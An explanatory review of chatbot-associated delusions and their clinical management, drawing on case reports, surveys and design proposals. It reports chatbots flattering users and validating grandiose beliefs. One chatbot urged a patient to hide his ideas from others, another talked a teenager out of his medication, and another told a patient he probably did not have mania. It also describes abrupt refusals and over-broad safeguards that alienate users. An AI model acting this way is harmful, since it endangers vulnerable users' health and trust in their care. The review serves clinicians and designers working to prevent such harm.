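Karthik Sarma's group in San Francisco is developing a questionnaire for problematic chatbot use. Sarma explains in UCSF Magazine that some of its questions come from screening for gambling and gaming problems, such as whether the person has tried to stop and couldn't. It also covers whether people can still complete tasks without a chatbot, whether they prefer it to friends and family, and whether they believe it over human experts or think it is conscious. Sarma considers the combination more worrying than any single answer. The questionnaire may identify dependence better than delusion, since many people who depend on chatbots for tasks such as writing email have no unusual beliefs.

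Saba and Weeks (2026), in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, want clinicians to ask about AI use as routinely as they ask about sleep or alcohol. In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?'* (2026), Saba suggests mentioning that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then asking whether the patient has tried it. He and Weeks would ask what helped as well as what went wrong.

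Many psychiatrists may need to learn more about chatbots before they can follow up on patients' answers about using them. In the American Psychiatric Association's member survey, *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), only 18% of respondents felt very informed about AI.

### How the log changed a diagnosis

The Danish student's case shows that a chat log can add information to a clinical assessment. His doctors had hesitated to diagnose mania because he generally slept normally, his spending and sex drive had not increased, and his mood was not clearly elated.

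His clinicians settled on the diagnosis after reading the log, where his grandiosity and raised self-esteem were much clearer than they had been on the ward. The diagnosis matters for his future care because mania often returns.

The log could have helped even more if the staff had read it while he was in hospital. They thought he was no longer psychotic when he went home, but he had written to ChatGPT about his beliefs throughout his stay, so a few recent pages might have shown he was still ill.

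*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, notes that some patients tell their doctors they use a chatbot but not what they write to it, and describes the missing content as missing clinical evidence. But a chat log may be the most private document a patient owns. The student's log included 200 pages of his diary, and such documents also contain other people's secrets. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that clinicians and patients go through excerpts together. A sensible selection might be the conversation in which the belief first appeared, one from the worst week and the most recent one.

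Chat logs can also distract doctors from other causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a runny nose, a mild fever, a fast heartbeat and confusion that came and went, all of which can point to a physical illness, and her doctors investigated her physical health extensively. A doctor who had read only the messages might have blamed the chatbot and not looked for a physical illness.

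A clinician cannot reliably infer a person's state of mind from text. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that a calm, flexible person and an agitated, rigid one can write much the same thing. Some of the patients at highest risk say very little. A chat log is best read alongside an interview and an account from someone who knows the patient.

### Sleep, drugs and mania first

Clinicians broadly agree on the usual treatment for the underlying illness. HMP Global Learning Network's conference report *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage at Psych Congress Elevate* recommends adding to this education about chatbots, careful notes and less exposure to harmful conversations. Olisaeloka and colleagues would start by restoring sleep, reducing drug use, limiting chatbot use and strengthening the patient's contact with other people.

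Poor sleep, drug use and mania are good places to start because each can keep a psychosis going after the patient stops using the chatbot, and doctors already know how to treat them. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* found no evidence that antipsychotics work differently when a delusion involves technology.

The London man's treatment followed this order. In the emergency department he took zopiclone to help him sleep and a single dose of lorazepam for agitation. On the ward he accepted olanzapine and kept taking zopiclone. He also had occupational therapy, music therapy and three sessions with a psychologist, who worked with him on controlling impulsive thoughts.

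Palaniyappan and Krishnadas treated the 19-year-old differently because his main problem was skipped doses. With his agreement and his parents', they replaced the daily tablets with a monthly injection of the same drug. They presented the injection as a way to avoid deciding about medication every day. It also gave Noah fewer chances to talk him out of taking it. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions. He was also disappointed in the chatbot for "misleading" him.

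His condition closely followed how regularly he accepted the injections, so the drug probably explains much of the change. But he was also using the chatbot less and seeing more people, and one case is not enough to separate these effects. There is good evidence that long-acting injections prevent relapse in general, but Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that nobody has tested them specifically on patients whom a chatbot has persuaded to stop taking their tablets.

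### "No ChatGPT" on a London ward

Some clinicians also recommend pausing the conversations. In the American Psychiatric Association podcast *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda*, Preda includes a pause in harmful exposure to AI in the first response, along with safety and a clinical assessment. The London case is the most detailed published example of how to carry out such a pause.

The man's family first restricted his access to his laptop. The ward staff then drew up a device care plan specifying "no ChatGPT". Shah and Morrin compare this to reducing harsh noise and light or adding routine, which wards often do for acutely ill patients. The staff also taught him about the limits of health information from AI.

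The plan depended on a judgement about his capacity, the legal term for a person's ability to make a particular decision. To have capacity, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. Capacity can differ between decisions and change over time. The doctors judged that the man lacked the capacity to decide about using chatbots while he was acutely ill. Weeks later, in the private unit, other doctors found that he had the capacity to refuse olanzapine and stopped prescribing it.

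The restriction also raised a question under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, including the right to receive information. Article 10 allows legal restrictions that are necessary for certain purposes, including protecting health. Shah and Morrin accept that "no ChatGPT" limited the man's rights, but they consider it proportionate because he lacked capacity and ChatGPT seemed to be reinforcing his delusions and undermining his treatment. The same restriction would have been hard to defend if he had used ChatGPT only for recipes.

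The plan applied specifically to chatbots and had a time limit, and staff reviewed it regularly. When he went home, his partner told the community team, "we do not want him on ChatGPT". By then he could see that the conversations had amplified his ideas and caused arguments with his family, and he agreed to continue the restriction. Shah and Morrin do not say how long the original limit was or how often staff reviewed the plan.

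They also say ChatGPT's role in his illness is unconfirmed. He improved within two weeks, but he was also sleeping, taking an antipsychotic and no longer using recreational drugs. The Danish student also recovered, although he kept writing to ChatGPT in hospital. Neither case shows whether restricting chatbot use speeds up recovery.

Taking the chatbot away has a precedent in the treatment of folie à deux. Doctors separated the pair in the hope that the secondary, the person who had taken on the other's belief, would give it up. They did not expect separation to cure the primary, who had been ill first. The London man, who had taken several drugs and barely slept, has more in common with the primary. By this analogy, taking away the chatbot might stop his delusion from growing, but he would still need treatment. Even the secondaries whom Arnone and colleagues reviewed were rarely treated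 with separation alone.

While a patient is on a ward, separating him from a chatbot is easier than separating two people who share a delusion. It is harder once he is at home with a phone. A chatbot with a memory feature can also continue the delusional story from earlier chats. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, who drew on the principles for shared delusions, therefore agreed with their patient to delete his chat history and turn off the memory feature. He could still use a chatbot for short tasks under supervision.

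### The case against bans

In *Chatbot psychosis*, Kumari and Otermans (2026) argue that restriction is unlikely to be effective or proportionate when so many people use chatbots. They prefer harm reduction, an approach best known from drug services, which tries to make a risky habit safer without requiring the person to give it up.

Some patients in the Danish records seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example as company, so a ban can remove something useful. Morrin and colleagues think chatbots may help some vulnerable people cope and destabilise others, and they do not advise patients to avoid AI altogether. According to Sapatkin, they speculate that a friendly, predictable chatbot could draw a patient's attention away from threatening voices. They offer no trial to support this idea.

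Bans also encourage secrecy. The 19-year-old was already becoming more secretive at home, and a ban would have given him another reason to hide what he was doing. ChatGPT had urged the Danish student to keep his ideas from people who did not understand him, and if a doctor had then taken away his phone, he might well have counted the doctor among them.

Patients may also trust their therapists less. Saba told Michigan Public that clients who feel judged will not want to work with their therapists. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, added that people often tell chatbots things they are afraid to tell anyone else, including suicidal thoughts. A patient who expects to lose the chatbot may also keep those thoughts to himself.

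These objections are strongest against an open-ended ban for someone who can make his own decisions, and much weaker against a short restriction for a man who lacks capacity and whose chatbot is telling him not to take his medicine. Even then, the staff need to explain the restriction to him and offer him other company.

Some professional bodies want a different kind of ban, on AI "therapy". *Healthcare bodies demand immediate ban on AI 'therapy'* (2026), issued in March by the College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, the Irish Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy and the Psychological Society of Ireland, called for legislation on behalf of organisations with 14,300 members. Depending on how lawmakers defined therapy, the ban might not cover a general-purpose program like ChatGPT, which the Danish, London and Californian patients all used.

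### Talking about the belief

In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist and patient look at how the patient reached a delusional belief, consider other explanations and test some of its predictions. This avoids both agreeing with the delusion, which strengthens it, and attacking it, which may drive the patient away. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* describes the therapist's task as balancing empathy with gentle questioning that loosens a rigid belief. A chatbot that keeps validating the belief makes it more rigid.

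Suppose a man believes that his chatbot has chosen him to end all wars. His therapist could acknowledge that the conversations have made him feel needed, without accepting that he has been chosen. She could then ask when he first thought he had this mission, what he had believed the day before, and whether the chatbot might write similar things to other people. If he grew angry, she could put off discussing the mission and ask how he had been sleeping.

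Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt investigators, told Psychiatric News that if clinicians and relatives take the experience seriously and are willing to talk about it, patients may start to rely on them for explanations instead of a chatbot.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas explored what Noah meant to their patient without arguing about whether it was right. They also discussed how its advice to stop his medication had put his health at risk. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, they explained that chatbots tend to agree with their users and are not conscious clinicians. This approach lets a patient recognize the harm without first giving up the delusion.

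*Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes cognitive therapy as the psychological treatment with the strongest evidence for persecutory delusions. Most of the published chatbot delusions are grandiose, so this evidence applies to them less directly. It is a relief for a patient to learn that nobody is poisoning her, but a man who learns that he has no mission loses something that made his life feel important, as Isham and colleagues' interviews with patients suggest. His therapist may need to help him find another source of purpose before he can doubt the mission.

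Another option is metacognitive training, which uses games and exercises to teach people about common reasoning errors. According to Psychiatric Times, group versions have had small to moderate effects on delusions.

Vaughan Bell and colleagues' 2005 report on internet delusions offers a model for testing a belief about a chatbot. In one of their cases, the therapist and patient used the internet together to check specific predictions that followed from the patient's delusion, and the results eventually counted against it. With the man who expects to end all wars, a similar test might have four steps:

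1. He states what he would expect if the mission were real, for example that the chatbot would give it to nobody else.
2. He and his therapist agree beforehand on which result would count against this.
3. They turn off the memory, open several new conversations and describe the same signs and ideas, but attribute them to an invented retired dentist.
4. They compare the replies with the ones he received.

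If the chatbot also told the dentist he was chosen, the original message would look much less personal. If a newer model told both of them to see a doctor, that would cast doubt on the earlier replies too. The London man informally ran this test when he tried his prompt on another model and got a more cautious answer.

The test could still fail. The man might decide that the chatbot was protecting his secret, or one enthusiastic reply might excite him again. It would be better to try it when he has slept and already has some doubts, and to avoid it during acute mania. Bell and colleagues' success with one patient is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the method works for chatbot-associated delusions.

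### Plans for patients and families

Relatives usually see the early signs before a doctor does. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose teaching them to watch for withdrawal and mood changes. In the published cases, the signs also included talking fast, sleeping little, keeping conversations secret and acting on a sudden mission. Relatives or friends took both the Danish student and the London man to hospital without first having to persuade them that the belief was false. A family worried about someone who has hardly slept for days shouldn't wait to do that either.

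The American Psychological Association has published simple rules for patients who use AI for their mental health. Two of them, summarised in epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), are to check a chatbot's advice elsewhere and to limit its use before it replaces sleep, work or seeing people. Someone who has been manic could make the limit more specific by agreeing not to use a chatbot after eleven at night. They should agree to this while well, because during an episode they will welcome the extra hours.

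Morrin and colleagues propose a fuller "digital safety plan" for people who have had psychotic episodes. The patient writes it with a clinician, much like an ordinary relapse plan, and puts part of it into the chatbot's standing instructions. Sapatkin describes four possible elements, which the retired bus driver from the earlier example might fill in like this after he recovered:

| Element | The bus driver's version |
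|---|---|
| Themes from past delusions | Angels in my phone; being chosen; ending war |
| Early warning signs | Two nights under five hours' sleep; cancelling Sunday lunch with my daughter |
| Permission for the chatbot to step in | If I write that I have been chosen, ask about my sleep and suggest that I ring her |
| A message to himself | "You were just as sure last spring. You were ill, and you got better." |

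Morrin and colleagues also suggest regular check-ins that prompt the user to reflect, and "digital advance statements". In an ordinary advance statement, a person records how they would like to be treated if they become too ill to say. A digital one could also name the people allowed to look after the patient's phone or read the log.

The message to himself is probably the most promising part, because he may accept advice from himself that he would reject from a doctor. The standing instructions look less reliable. He could delete them or open a different chatbot, and in Luthra's tests the effect of telling a model to be honest wore off within a few turns. The instructions would also add the old themes to every conversation, even one about bus timetables, and the model might bring up the angel unprompted.

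So the plan should also work without the chatbot. The bus driver's daughter and doctor could each keep a copy and know what to do if he cancels lunch. *Developing good practice indicators to assist mental health practitioners* lists practices that expert panels agreed on for young people's online activity in general, including recognising harmful patterns and finding offline alternatives. The 19-year-old's safety plan provided an offline alternative by replacing Noah with a social anxiety group as his main source of support.

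### What developers could change

Kumari and Otermans think everyone shares responsibility for preventing harm, but that developers bear more of it because they control the design. Their proposals include having chatbots express uncertainty more clearly and make fewer overly affirming, authoritative or personalised claims. For example, when the London man asked ChatGPT what mania was, it explained why he probably did not have it. It could have listed the signs of mania, noted that he had mentioned not sleeping, and told him to speak to the doctors around him.

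A chatbot has to recognise that something is wrong before it can respond well, and the last message may not show it. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends following the whole conversation, including how certain the user becomes and whether they still consider contrary evidence. One message about a destiny may be harmless, but forty sent between two and five in the morning, each more certain than the last, are a reason to act.

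Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend prompts to take a break and "sleep nudges" when use becomes very intense. They also want companies to test for sycophancy before release, explain when and why a safeguard has been activated, and connect users quickly with human help in a crisis. Morrin and colleagues also recommend reminders that the chatbot is not human. These reminders are easy to add, but Brosnahan and Lipińska describe users who absorb a chatbot's denials into the delusion, which is a reason not to rely on reminders.

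Cutting off a conversation could also do harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* compares a chatbot that abruptly refuses to continue with a psychotherapist who walks out when the session becomes difficult. Patients whose psychotherapy ends early tend to do worse, and an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt a caller's help. These findings concern help given by people, so they do not prove that a chatbot's refusal is harmful, but they suggest that a chatbot should explain why it is stopping and direct the user to a person.

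Several groups want clinicians and patients to help design chatbots. Tom Pollak of King's College London told The Independent that AI companies should have psychiatrists on their safety teams. Kumari and Otermans would include people who have experienced psychosis. Such people may notice problems that an engineer would miss. For example, an apparently caring message about "safety guidelines" can sound like proof of censorship to someone who already suspects it.

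Finally, clinicians need somewhere to report suspected harm. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* proposes a system modelled on pharmacovigilance, in which doctors and companies report suspected side effects of drugs already on sale. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* would combine brief reports from clinicians with chat logs that patients agree to donate, and link them to later hospital admissions, changes of medication and self-harm. A useful report would have to give the model, its version and the date, because a chatbot, unlike a tablet, can change within a week. The New Hampshire case report would be of little use to such a system because it does not name the AI tools.

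### What companies have done so far

Companies have adopted some of these measures. The earliest was a crude limit on conversation length, which Microsoft imposed temporarily in 2023 after its Bing chatbot produced disturbing messages late in a long conversation with a journalist. Microsoft acknowledged that long conversations were more likely to drift from the intended tone.

OpenAI has published more about delusions than the competitors that appear in the cases and studies covered here. In an October 2025 post, it estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or mania and described changes to how ChatGPT responds to them. It also reported adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions, expanding access to crisis lines, and routing sensitive conversations to safer models. *DelusionEval* found that later GPT models endorsed delusions much less often in tests. This is progress, but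 no published trial has measured whether these changes reduce delusions among users.

Companies have also started to test longer conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a 40-turn test from OpenAI in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed more stable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published results from multi-turn tests that December. Both companies' tests concerned suicide and self-harm, so they provide little evidence about grandiose delusions, in which the user may be cheerful, polite and full of plans. A 40-turn conversation is also short compared with the Danish student's months of writing.

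Detecting delusions automatically risks interfering with ordinary religious and creative life. A churchgoer may write that God has called her to work in Kenya, and a novelist may spend all night writing in the voice of a messiah. A system that reacts to words such as "chosen" or "prophecy" would flag both. Many of the people it flagged might be well, as with OpenAI's weekly estimate. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns that intrusive or rigid safeguards may drive users away, possibly to a chatbot with fewer protections.

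But exempting anything labelled as fiction would be too lenient, since one user in the Stanford logs began with a story and came to believe that a character was real. A better solution is to match the response to the evidence. If the only sign is religious or grand language, the chatbot can answer normally without declaring that the user is special. If the user also mentions sleepless nights or growing certainty, it can ask about them and suggest a break. If the user is about to stop taking medication or is in danger of self-harm or another immediate risk, it should urge them to get help at once and tell them how to reach a person. The churchgoer would then hardly notice the system, and the novelist might at worst have to explain that she is staying up to meet a deadline.
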